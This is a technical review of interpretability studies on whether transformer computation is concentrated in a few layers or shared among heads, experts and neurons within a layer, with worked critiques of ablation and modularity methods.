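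*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the weights of the indirect-object circuit one head at a time. It traces the signal that a name has occurred twice from a head in layer 3 to one in layer 8, which makes a name-mover head in layer 9 attend less to that name. Removing the components that respond to "John" from the layer 3 head greatly weakened its attention to the earlier "John". These findings match the roles that Wang and colleagues had given to the same heads, so heads still seem to be useful units of explanation in this case. However, the decomposition lacks a component specific to "Mary", the name that the model has to copy.

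### Modules in the wiring

Researchers looked for modules across whole networks before anyone applied these methods to language models. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines a module as a set of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. By this definition, a layer of an ordinary neural network cannot be a module, because its neurons have no direct connections to each other. Any module with internal connections must cross layers, so we learn nothing new by finding that modules do.

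The experiments used small networks that classify images, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After training, the researchers gradually removed 90% of the connections, a process called pruning, and divided the neurons into four clusters $X_1, \dots, X_4$. They scored each division by

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections between cluster $i$ and the rest of the network, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strength of all connections of each neuron in the cluster. Each term is the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside, so a modular network has a low score.

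For each trained network, the researchers shuffled the weights within every layer to create 320 random networks for comparison. On clothing images, all ten trained networks scored lower than all of their shuffled versions. On handwritten digits, seven of ten did, but on a harder set of photographs only one did. The differences were modest even where they were consistent. On clothing images, an average of 47% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with 50% in the shuffled networks. The researchers call the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

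Training methods can make networks more modular. Dropout increased modularity on all three datasets, although it was expected to reduce it because it discourages neurons from relying on a few particular inputs. On the clothing dataset, the share of connection strength leading outside a cluster fell to 43%.

But clusters of connections don't necessarily correspond to distinct functions. In another experiment, networks memorised random labels for images of pure noise. This task had no meaningful subtasks to divide among modules, yet after pruning these networks were about as modular as the ones trained on images of clothing. Networks that failed to memorise the labels were mostly no more modular than their shuffled versions. So learning seems to produce clusters even when the task has no natural parts.

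*Clusterability in Neural Networks*, by the same group, replaced this paper in 2021. The original method doesn't apply directly to transformers because it covers only connections between adjacent layers, while a transformer's residual stream connects every layer to all later ones.

Another approach defines a module by what it does. In 2021, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber kept a trained network's weights fixed and learned a mask that retained only the weights needed for a particular function. The retained weights form the module, which may lie within one layer or span several.

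Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that learned masks usually reveal how a network works, because the search only has to find parts that give the right output when everything else is absent. For the princess prompt, they required only that the important subcomponents predict "her" on their own, and found a set of six that did so with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the full model. But when an optimiser chose which of the remaining subcomponents to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. The prediction also depends on other subcomponents that suppress competing answers. A learned mask could therefore make a computation seem concentrated in far fewer parts, and perhaps fewer layers, than the model uses.

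### Groups of neurons that are active together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for modules in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the activity of MLP neurons in all layers on texts such as mathematics, code and translation. They then grouped the neurons and texts jointly, so that the neurons in each group were especially active on that group's texts.

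The groups correspond to recognisable topics. With the number of groups set to ten, one group in the 3-billion-parameter model covered algorithmic programming. With twenty, programming was divided among more specialised groups, including one for analysing and debugging code. The groups were also distributed differently over the layers, with one for retrieving information mainly in lower layers and one for mathematics and code extending deeper.

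This loosely supports the idea that different functions use different layers, but the method makes several assumptions, including that each neuron belongs to exactly one group. In the example with three features, neuron 1 contributes to all three, so assigning it to one would misrepresent the other two. The method uses the one-group rule as a simplification to capture each neuron's primary function.

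The method also favours groups of similar size. It maximises the average activity within groups multiplied by a balance score,

$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and group $k$ has $|U_k|$ neurons and $|S_k|$ texts. Suppose there are 100 neurons, and 100 texts split evenly between two groups. If each group has 50 neurons, the balance score is 2,500. If one has 5 neurons and the other has 95, it is 475. The uneven division would need more than five times the average activity to win, so the method would rarely find a function that depends on a handful of neurons. Its large groups are therefore poor evidence that computation is spread out.

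The groups might also reflect what a text is about rather than what the model does with it. Neurons that respond to programming vocabulary would be active together on code even if they contributed nothing to solving the problem. With ten groups in the largest model, a simple classifier identified a text's category from the groups' average activity 75% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with groups from the best ordinary clustering method, so Yu and colleagues' groups were only slightly more informative. Ablating the groups, as Han and colleagues did with domain-specific neurons, would be a better test of function.

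### What different units mean for the two halves

The choice of units matters most for the claim that computation is spread out within layers. The same layer can have a high effective number of neurons or heads but a low effective number of subcomponents, as with attention to recent tokens. To show that computation really is spread out, a researcher would need to get this result with several kinds of unit, because any one kind might split a single mechanism into many pieces.

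The claim that computation is concentrated in a few layers depends less on this choice, because a module can cross layers and still involve only a few of them. For example, the pathway that carries the gender of "princess" uses the first and last of four layers. Each subcomponent also belongs to a known layer, so one can still add up how much each layer contributes.

Over ordinary text, Bushnaq and colleagues' model used an average of 44.6 important subcomponents per token in the first layer, 18.9 in the second, 49.5 in the third and 92.0 in the fourth. Putting these counts into the formula in place of damages gives an effective number of about 3.2 layers out of four, so the computation is not very concentrated by this measure. But the counts are averaged over every kind of prediction and give all important subcomponents equal weight, so particular behaviours could still depend on fewer layers.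 Testing this would require removing the subcomponents for one behaviour a layer at a time and measuring the damage.

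## Whether the work of a layer is shared among its parts

If the heads in a layer share its work, removing one should do much less damage than removing several, so researchers have compared the two. But many of the groups they removed include heads from several layers. Those heads can share work even if each layer relies on only one of them, so removing them together doesn't by itself show that heads within a layer share its work.

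### A layer is a bigger unit than a head

Removing one of the layers critical for mathematics cuts accuracy by more than half, while removing a single head often makes little difference. We should expect a layer to matter more than a head however the model divides its work, because a layer is much larger. In GPT-2 small, a layer has about 7.1 million weights and a head has about 197,000, or one thirty-sixth as many. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the heads in a layer share its work.

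Suppose two models each have ten layers of ten heads, and the heads' contributions add up. In model A, every head contributes 1 point. In model B, the ten heads in one layer contribute 10 points each, and the other heads contribute nothing.

| What we remove | Damage in model A | Damage in model B |
|---|---|---|
| One head (in the critical layer for B) | 1 | 10 |
| One whole layer (the critical one for B) | 10 | 100 |
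| Ten heads, one from each layer | 10 | 10 |

Removing a layer does ten times as much damage as removing a head in both models, so comparing the two doesn't show whether computation is concentrated in a few layers. Comparing the second and third rows does, because the same number of heads is removed in both. In model A, removing ten heads does the same damage wherever they are, but in model B it does ten times as much damage when they are all in the critical layer as when they aren't.

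An effective number of heads should be judged relative to the number of heads in the layer, just as an effective number of layers should be relative to the model's depth. Whole-layer experiments usually remove the MLP as well as the heads, and the MLP has two thirds of a layer's weights in GPT-2 small, so not all of the damage is due to losing the heads.

### Groups of heads that span several layers

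*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested vision-language models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, by asking what colour the object usually is. In each model, it found a group of heads that helps the model answer from memory ("red") instead of from the picture. Setting the whole group to zero switched most of the answers to the colour in the picture. The paper lists every head in these groups, so we can count how many layers they occupy.

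| Model | Heads in the group | Layers they occupy | Most heads in any one layer | Answers flipped by the leading head | Answers flipped by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 5 of 36 | 3 of 16 | 41% | 85% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 9 of 28 | 3 of 28 | 9% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 13 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 26% | 75% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 7 of 26 | 2 of 8 | 59% | 96% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 7 of 42 | 4 of 16 | 18% | 89% |

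No layer in any of the five models has more than a quarter of its heads in the group. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads share the work across nine layers, with one to three in each. This is closer to the opposite of the claim, since computation is spread over many layers and concentrated in a few heads within each.

The selection method may exaggerate the concentration within layers. It picks only heads whose effect is more than two standard deviations from the centre, which will always be a small minority. If the other 25 heads in a layer each contributed a little, this method would miss them. In Qwen-VL 7B, about a third of the answers survived the removal of the whole group, so other components probably contribute there.

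The logit margins mentioned earlier suggested that the heads in Qwen-VL 7B add up their contributions rather than back each other up, and the flipped answers support this. Removing the whole group flipped 145 of 212 answers, but only 21 of those could be flipped by removing a single head. The leading head alone flipped 20 answers and the second head flipped 15. If the group also flips every answer that a single head flips, nearly all of the second head's 15 must be answers that the leading head flipped too. Different heads therefore flip the same few answers, presumably those where the remembered colour was only slightly ahead. In the rest, its lead was presumably larger, so flipping them took the loss of many heads together.

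The same overlap occurs in PaliGemma 3B, where the leading head could flip 70 of the 75 answers that some single head could flip.

### The induction heads and their helpers

The heads that GPT-2 small uses for induction are also spread over several layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* looks for groups of heads using only the model's weights. For each pair of heads, it measures how well the later one can read what the earlier one writes to the residual stream:

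$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}.$$

$W$ is the matrix the earlier head uses to write, $R$ is a matrix the later head uses to read, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes. A standard clustering method then groups heads that have many unusually strong connections.

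One of the resulting groups has 30 of the model's 144 heads, including the five that behave most clearly like induction heads. To test what the group does, the model was given 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. It can predict only the second block, by copying the first. The difference in loss between the blocks, about 12.4 nats, measures how well it copies. The table gives the share of this difference that disappears when each head's output is replaced by its average, along with the median for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

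| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Copying lost with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Whole group except induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The author says that removing the whole group does far more damage than the sum of its parts, and takes this as a sign of redundancy. But the first three rows sum to 76.2%, so removing these three parts together does only about 1.2 times as much damage as removing them separately. Redundancy is much clearer within the 25 heads that aren't induction heads. The damage from removing the previous-token head and the damage from removing the other 24 add up to 15.4%, but removing all 25 together does 72.9%, or 4.7 times as much. This may be because some of the 24 can do the previous-token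 head's job when it is missing.

If we instead divide the group into the five induction heads and the other 25, the separate losses sum to 133.7% and the ratio is 0.71. The loss can't be much more than 100%, so this ratio could not have been much higher than 0.75 even if the two sets were partly redundant. Ratios are therefore uninformative when each separate loss is already most of the possible loss.

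None of these comparisons tests heads from a single layer. The group spans at least eight of the 12 layers. Even the five induction heads are in three layers (two in layer 5, one in layer 6 and two in layer 7, counting from zero), and the previous-token head is in layer 4. To test for sharing within a layer, one could remove the two induction heads in layer 5 separately and then together.

In GPT-2 medium, the five clearest induction heads are in five different layers, and removing all five reduces the model's copying by only 4.7%. Removing the other 42 heads in their group reduces it by 75.4%, and removing all 47 reduces it by 93.4%. This larger model seems to have more heads that can perform the same function, but they are again spread across layers.

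### Redundancy in six layers of Gemma 4

*Borrowed Geometry* also reports redundancy across layers. It freezes six layers of Gemma 4 31B and trains only a small interface that feeds in bit patterns and reads out answers. The author concludes that the computation is distributed across the six layers and that alternative paths compensate when a single head is lost.

The evidence supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The four selected heads are far from sufficient, but they are nearly indispensable on three of the four tasks. If other paths could replace them, the error should have stayed low without them. It did so only on associative recall, a task that requires returning the item stored with a given key.

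The results for single heads also suggest that heads are not redundant on most tasks. On binary addition, separately removing two heads in layer 27 raised the error per bit by 0.22 and 0.17. The error can rise by less than 0.3 before the model is guessing, so the ratio for this pair can't be higher than about 0.75. Each head seems necessary for most of the task.

### Choosing a fair control

Removing any 30 heads will usually do some damage, and removing heads from an important layer may do more damage than removing them elsewhere. A fair control should therefore match the tested set's number of heads in each layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* draws five such random sets for each group it tests and removes them in the same way as the group itself.

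This control also tests whether all the heads in a layer contribute equally to copying. If they did, removing a random set with the same number of heads per layer should reduce copying as much as removing the chosen group. In GPT-2 small, removing the chosen group reduces copying by 94.7%, and removing a random set reduces it by a median of 1.9%. In GPT-2 medium, the figures are 93.4% and 2.0%. So induction is not shared evenly among all the heads in a layer. A layer could still have several important heads, since 30 heads in 8 to 12 layers is about three per layer.

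Removing the 24 remaining heads in GPT-2 small's group reduced copying by 13.5%, but removing one of the five random sets reduced it by 36.1%. The result for these 24 heads alone is therefore no better than chance, even though they clearly matter when the previous-token head is also missing.

Larger groups make it difficult to draw a proper control. In Pythia-2.8B, the group has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. There aren't enough other heads in those layers, so half of each layer-matched control consists of heads from the group itself. Removing these controls causes a 90.5% loss, almost as much as removing the whole group (97.1%). Random sets of the same size that avoid the group cause only a 2.9% loss, but they come from different layers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of choosing particular heads from that of choosing particular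 layers.

GPT-Neo-125M fails a more basic check. Removing random sets of heads from outside the group reduces its copying by 63.5%, so the model breaks easily whichever heads one removes. The author rightly treats this result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

Comparisons between removed heads may need to match more than the heads' number and layer. *Borrowed Geometry* also trained an agent for a simulated robot task with cubes, using only layer 26 of Gemma 4. Removing one selected head lowered the agent's success rate by 53 percentage points, 3.2 times as much as removing another head from the same layer. But some heads have larger output weights than others, so removing them changes the residual stream more. Removing the selected head lowered success only 1.2 times as much as removing a head with output weights of similar size. Much of the 3.2-fold difference may therefore have come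 from the size of the weights rather than the head's function.

### Heads in one layer can do different jobs

The heads in a layer could share its work equally, or they could do different jobs, so that only a few matter for any one behaviour. *HydraHead* reports the second pattern for retrieving information from long texts in Qwen3-1.7B. A few heads in a layer added substantially to the logit of the right answer, while many others in the same layer added almost nothing. Most of the important heads were in deeper layers. The outputs of whole layers, by contrast, changed only gradually with depth, so there were no clear boundaries between layers with different functions.

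Direct contributions don't show whether the model depends on a head, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They changed the answer in a text, such as by replacing one number with another, and copied each head's output from the changed text into a run on the original. They scored the head by

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{m(x) - m_{\text{patched}}}{m(x) - m(x')},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer, $x$ is the original text and $x'$ is the changed one. A head scores 0 if the replacement makes no difference and 1 if it alone has the full effect of changing the text. During this test, the researchers held the outputs of later attention layers at their original values so that later heads couldn't compensate. This should expose some heads that an ordinary ablation would miss because of self-repair. They then looked for earlier heads that supply information to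 the high-scoring ones, and found nearly all of them within about two rounds of searching.

They used these scores to build a more efficient model. The highest-ranked heads kept ordinary attention, which can look up any earlier token, while the others got linear attention, which compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory. A model that kept ordinary attention in an eighth of its heads did about as well on long texts as a model that kept it in a quarter of its layers. This comparison is fairer than comparing the removal of one head with the removal of one layer, because both models can be measured by the share of attention left unchanged. The result suggests that many heads, even in useful layers, don't need precise retrieval.

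But the models were still training after the change, as in Voita and colleagues' pruning experiment, so the remaining heads could have taken over some of the work. The replaced heads also continued to process the text in a different way. The result concerns only retrieval, and heads that are inactive during it may be important for something else.

### Sharing inside a single layer

Better evidence of sharing within a layer comes from much smaller networks. Ye trained ten transformers, each with four layers of four heads, to sort number sequences. Ye then picked components that had large gradients but did little damage when removed individually.

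The 14-fold superadditivity mentioned earlier is the joint loss from these components (43.8 points of accuracy) divided by their mean single loss (3.1 points). Dividing by the sum of the single losses instead would give a smaller ratio, which depends on how many components Ye removed together. Ye doesn't give this number, but the accuracies are all whole percentages, so the average loss for two components would end in .0 or .5. Four of the ten runs have other averages, such as 2.7 and 3.6, and must therefore involve at least three components. Over all ten runs, 35 heads met Ye's criterion, or 3.5 per run. If these were the components removed, the single losses sum to about 11 points and the ratio is about 4. That is smaller than 14, or than the 7 we would get for two components, but it still indicates redundancy.

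Of these 35 heads, 21 were in the second layer, 10 in the first, 4 in the third and none in the last. That is about two of the second layer's four heads in an average run, so much of the redundancy could lie within that layer. But the joint removal also included heads from other layers. Removing only the second-layer heads together would show whether they back each other up.

The way Ye chose the heads also raises the ratio. Ye chose heads partly because removing each one alone did little damage, which favours heads that have backups and heads for which the damage from removing them happened to be underestimated. The ratio would probably be lower for all the heads in a layer.

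*Marginals Before Conditionals* gives a clearer example of a layer that uses all its heads, but without redundancy. Its small transformer learned to match each string with one of $K$ possible answers, using an extra code that identifies the correct one. A model that did not use the code would have a loss of $\log K$, or 3.0 nats when $K = 20$. With the same $K$, removing any one of the four first-layer heads from the trained model raised the loss by 3.28 to 3.69 nats, so the effective number of heads is 4.0.

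Each of these losses is larger than the whole benefit of the code. If each of the four heads supplied a quarter of that benefit, we would expect losses of about 0.75 nats. Every head therefore seems necessary, which corresponds to a ratio below 1, although the author did not remove all four heads together. The author also warns that zero ablation may have distorted these results.

The heads were less equal while the model was still learning to use the code. At that stage, removing one first-layer head raised the loss by 1.72 nats, while removing any one of the other three raised it by just over 1. The author suggests that the head with the larger effect was the first to specialise in passing on the code. An experiment run partway through training could therefore have shown the layer's work to be more concentrated in one head than it was at the end.

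The robot agent in *Borrowed Geometry* offers a similar test on a layer from a large language model. The author removed each of layer 26's 32 heads in turn. The agent succeeded 63.3% of the time when intact, and removing a head cost 25.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20.4. For $n$ heads whose damages have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2},$$

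which gives about 20 of the 32 heads, if we assume that no removal improved performance. The single losses sum to about 829 points, while removing every head could cost at most 63.3. The superadditivity ratio is therefore no higher than 0.08. Most of the heads matter here, and they do not substitute for each other.

This is perhaps the best evidence in these experiments that many heads in one layer share its work. But each head's result comes from only 30 attempts, so individual losses are uncertain by roughly 10 points. Random errors make the heads look less equal than they are, so the true effective number could be higher. However, a robot task requires a long series of correct actions, and a small disturbance from any head might spoil one, so some of the loss could reflect a fragile agent rather than useful work by each head.

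The robot agent also has only one transformer layer, and the models in the other two studies have four. A model with so few layers almost has to use many heads in the same layer. In the vision-language models and GPT-2 small, which have more layers, the work was spread across layers instead. So the evidence for sharing within a layer comes mostly from shallow models, where computation is almost bound to be concentrated in a few layers.

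### Neurons that feed the induction heads

MLP neurons might fit the claim better than attention heads, because each layer has many more of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also ranks the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly they connect to each of the five induction heads. For each head, between 76 and 142 of the 200 most strongly connected neurons are in layer 4. If neurons from all the layers before the head were equally likely to rank in the top 200, we would expect about 29 to 40 from layer 4.

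Removing the 100 highest-ranked neurons overall reduced the model's copying by only 0.6%. Removing 300 reduced it by 3.4%, and removing 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of 1,000 neurons with the same number in each layer. So no small set of neurons is responsible for the copying, but the connected neurons do matter as a group.

The average loss per neuron rises as the set grows, from 0.006% with 100 neurons to about 0.02% with 1,000. If the losses simply added up, we would expect the average to fall, since the lower-ranked neurons should matter less. The increase may mean that the neurons are partly redundant, but the ranking uses only weights and might not put the most important neurons first.

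This result is close to the full pattern, since one layer is overrepresented and its work is spread over many neurons. However, induction depends mainly on heads, and neurons play a minor part in it. The author also removed neurons from several layers together, so we don't know how much of the 19.5% comes from layer 4.

### Do the same heads do the work after retraining?

If the same heads do the same job in separately trained models, that suggests the division of labour within a layer is not arbitrary. Ye reports that some heads played stable roles in the sorting transformers. Two heads in the second layer had large gradients but little individual effect in 6 of the 10 runs, and one head in the last layer had small gradients but a large individual effect in 7 of 10.

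These numbers are less striking next to the averages for their layers. A head in the second layer met the first description in 5.3 runs on average, and a head in the last layer met the second in 4.3. With four heads in a layer, one would often reach 6 or 7 by chance. There is also little reason to expect heads to match across runs, because heads in the same layer differ before training only in their random starting weights. The results are better evidence that layers have stable roles, since none of the 35 heads with large gradients and little individual effect was in the last layer.

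In *Borrowed Geometry*, the weights of Gemma 4 stay fixed while the interface is retrained, yet the same heads can change roles. On associative recall, removing the most important head from one trained system raised the error by 0.10. In a later test, removing four heads, including that one, raised it by only 0.02. The author attributes this to each new interface being able to use a different set of heads that does the same matching. So a head may be critical in one system and replaceable in another with identical transformer weights.

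The result for the robot task was more consistent. The author trained five agents with different random seeds, and the selected head in layer 26 did more damage than the comparison head in all five. It did between 1.2 and 3.2 times as much damage, with an average of 1.8 times.

Heads seem more stable when neither the model nor its interface is retrained. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* repeated its search on a second set of pictures, with conflicts such as a cube-shaped watermelon or a snowman in a desert. It found 19 of Qwen-VL 7B's original 21 heads again, and all 12 of PaliGemma 10B's. The groups are therefore not specific to colours, but another training run might still divide the work differently.

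## Whether the pattern holds across architectures, sizes and kinds of data

Retraining one model is a fairly weak test of generality, because the copies share the same design. Transformers in use today differ much more. Many let attention heads share parts, some split each MLP into dozens of smaller networks, and some process images or gene activity instead of text.

### Heads that share keys and values

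An attention head uses queries and keys to determine where it attends, and values to hold the information it takes from each position. In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, because a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

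If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n$ query heads. Counting heads from zero, query head $i$ collects

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor},$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the size of a head, and $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ is the number of the key-value head that serves it.

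Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use the original design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect-object identification, induction, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance.

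| Task | Removals in Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Removals in Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts known to all three models | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task in the first place. Venkatesh concludes that circuits are far more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention, and that architecture matters more than size.

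But one removal disables a different share of a layer's attention in the two families. Setting a key-value head's values to zero disables every query head that uses it, which is six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two key-value heads per layer, so one removal disables half of a layer's attention, compared with a sixteenth in Pythia-1.4B.

If we count query heads instead, most of the difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia disappears. On the indirect-object task, the single removal in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven query heads, more than the two to five disabled in Pythia. On induction, six removals could disable up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and up to 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 22 and 28 in the Pythia models of similar size. Only factual recall still looks more concentrated in Qwen2.5, and even there, four removals were enough in Pythia-6.9B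 when Venkatesh tested it on all the facts it could recall.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer, and removing the first layer ruins nearly everything a language model does. As a control, Venkatesh removed random heads from middle layers, which did no harm. This shows that the first layer is special, but not that it does anything specific to these tasks. Venkatesh also found that the same heads mattered for easy and hard facts in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia, and took the overlap in Qwen2.5 as a sign of stable circuits, though general damage would produce the same overlap.

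Zeroing the top head in Qwen2.5-1.5B made the wrong name's logit 1.03 higher than the correct name's. Losing the information about the names would only have made the two logits about equal, so the zeroed values probably also disrupted later layers.

Some of Venkatesh's numbers also conflict. The table gives one removal for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the text gives eight. In the text, Venkatesh attributes a 97.2% drop in Qwen2.5-1.5B to a single key-value head, but a table lists the same drop for all the heads in the first layer. The two families also differ in their training data and tokenisers, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

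### Experts inside a layer

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Computation within the layer is therefore concentrated by design for each token. But different tokens can use different experts, so a behaviour that involves many tokens may depend on most of the experts.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts form modules in Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. Each layer has one expert that is always active and 128 others, eight of which process any given token. The researchers recorded which experts the router favoured for three languages and three kinds of task, and picked a family of 16 experts for each. They registered the six families before running any ablations,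 so the results could not influence the choice.

They then prevented the router from using one family at a time. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

- Blocking it raised the loss on its own kind of text by more than blocking random sets of 16 experts did (the threshold was the random average plus two standard deviations).
- The largest rise on another language, or on another kind of task, was at most a third of that.

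| Family | Rise in loss on its own text (nats) | Threshold from random sets | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics met both conditions, but only Arabic still did when the researchers allowed for sampling error. The limit of one third is also arbitrary, and Spanish passed by only 0.002 while code failed by only 0.009.

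The results also depended on the measure. The mathematics experts looked fairly specific when the researchers measured loss, but blocking them lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general reasoning. The mathematics test had only 25 questions.

Salomone and colleagues conclude that modules are rare in this model, but their test may have missed some because of how it grouped experts into families. Each family appears to consist of 16 expert numbers, which the researchers blocked in every layer. Experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks, and there is no reason to expect them to do related jobs. If the model relied on expert 30 in one layer and expert 71 in another to process Arabic, a family defined by number would contain only part of that module, along with many unrelated experts.

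The researchers also used Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, to check that their method could detect modules. Their evidence from this model is about which experts the router chose for different texts, so it does not show that their ablation test would detect a module.

Another experiment is more relevant to how work is spread within a layer. The researchers blocked up to 32 experts, a quarter of the total, choosing those that all kinds of text used most. Accuracy on general reasoning declined gradually, falling by about 11 points when all 32 were blocked. No small set of these experts seems indispensable, but the router sends tokens to other experts when its first choices are unavailable. The experiment therefore shows how well other experts can fill in, not how much each expert normally contributes. Because the researchers blocked experts in all layers at once, they could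 not tell whether some layers matter more than others.

### How many connections a prediction needs

The experiments described so far tested particular tasks. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) instead asked how much of a model is needed to predict the next token of ordinary text. They treated the model as a graph of connections. Each attention connection carries what one head moves from one token position to another, while other connections carry the output of an MLP or pass the residual stream on unchanged. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a text of 100 tokens gives about 5 million connections, over 99% of them in attention.

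They estimated what they call computation density as follows:

1. Starting from the model's output and working backwards, they kept only connections that carried a large enough vector.
2. They set the other connections to zero and ran the model.
3. They compared its predictions $\hat{P}$ with those of the full model, $P$, by the total variation distance, $\epsilon = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - \hat{P}(v)|$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.
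4. They repeated this with different thresholds and calculated the area under the curve of error against the share of connections kept, $s$:

$$\rho = \int_0^1 \epsilon(s)\,ds.$$

If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as $s$ increases, the density is 0.5. If it reaches 0 with a tenth of the connections, the density is 0.05.

In 13 models with up to 13 billion parameters, the error fell roughly linearly, and most densities were in the middle of the range. With 30% of its connections, OLMo2-7B could at best reproduce the most likely fifth of its probability distribution. The researchers concluded that computation in language models is generally dense.

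A few months later, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. Their new search compared each connection only with others that feed into the same point, and added the most important one at each step. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the models recovered 40 to 60% of the probability, and adding more connections raised that share only slowly.

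The improved search probably explains much of the difference. Either method can show that a set of connections is sufficient, but not that it is the smallest such set, so a better search can only lower the estimate. The second study also used texts about twice as long. Longer texts have many more attention connections, so the same number of important ones makes up a smaller share.

A small share of connections can still involve many heads. In the example with 5 million connections, 0.1% is about 5,000. If half of those are in attention, as in Qwen3-14B, there are more than two on average for each of the 1,024 heads. The results for whole components suggest moderate concentration. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most frequent 20% of components accounted for 80% of the connections in these small sets.

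The same sets were also somewhat concentrated by depth. In Qwen3-14B, about 80% of the connections came from the early and early-middle layers, while later layers became more important as the search recovered the less likely tokens. But this is a broad range of layers. The method also has weaknesses for locating computation, because it assumes that larger vectors matter more and uses zero ablation.

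Density also varied with the input in similar ways across models. In both studies, the densities of two models on the same texts had an average correlation of about 0.5. Predictions needed more connections when the next word was rare and, to a smaller extent, when the model was uncertain. In three of the five models tested on text they had generated, density fell as the text grew longer.

A model may use fewer components for a task with common, predictable answers than for one with rare answers, simply because the common words are easier to predict. Researchers would need to match tasks for word frequency and predictability before concluding that the model organises its computation differently for each.

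### Larger models

Larger models might spread the same job over more components. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence of this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task and subject-verb agreement, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The number of heads and MLPs in the circuit rose with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

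These correlations do not show that computation is more spread out in larger models. A circuit could grow from 15 of 150 components in a small model to 100 of 1,000 in a large one and still make up 10% of the model. The correlations also do not show whether the extra components are in the same layers or in additional ones. Venkatesh's results for larger Pythia models show no steady trend. The number of removals needed to break induction rose from 22 to 28 between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, while the number for factual recall fell from 135 to 50 and then rose to 93.

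Tigges and colleagues found that models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters did the indirect-object task in the same main steps, with small differences in the kinds of heads involved. The size of the circuits changed more. The heads performing a step could also change during training. In Pythia-160M, one name-mover head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads replaced it. So a general rule about the steps of a computation could hold across model sizes even if there is no rule about which heads perform them.

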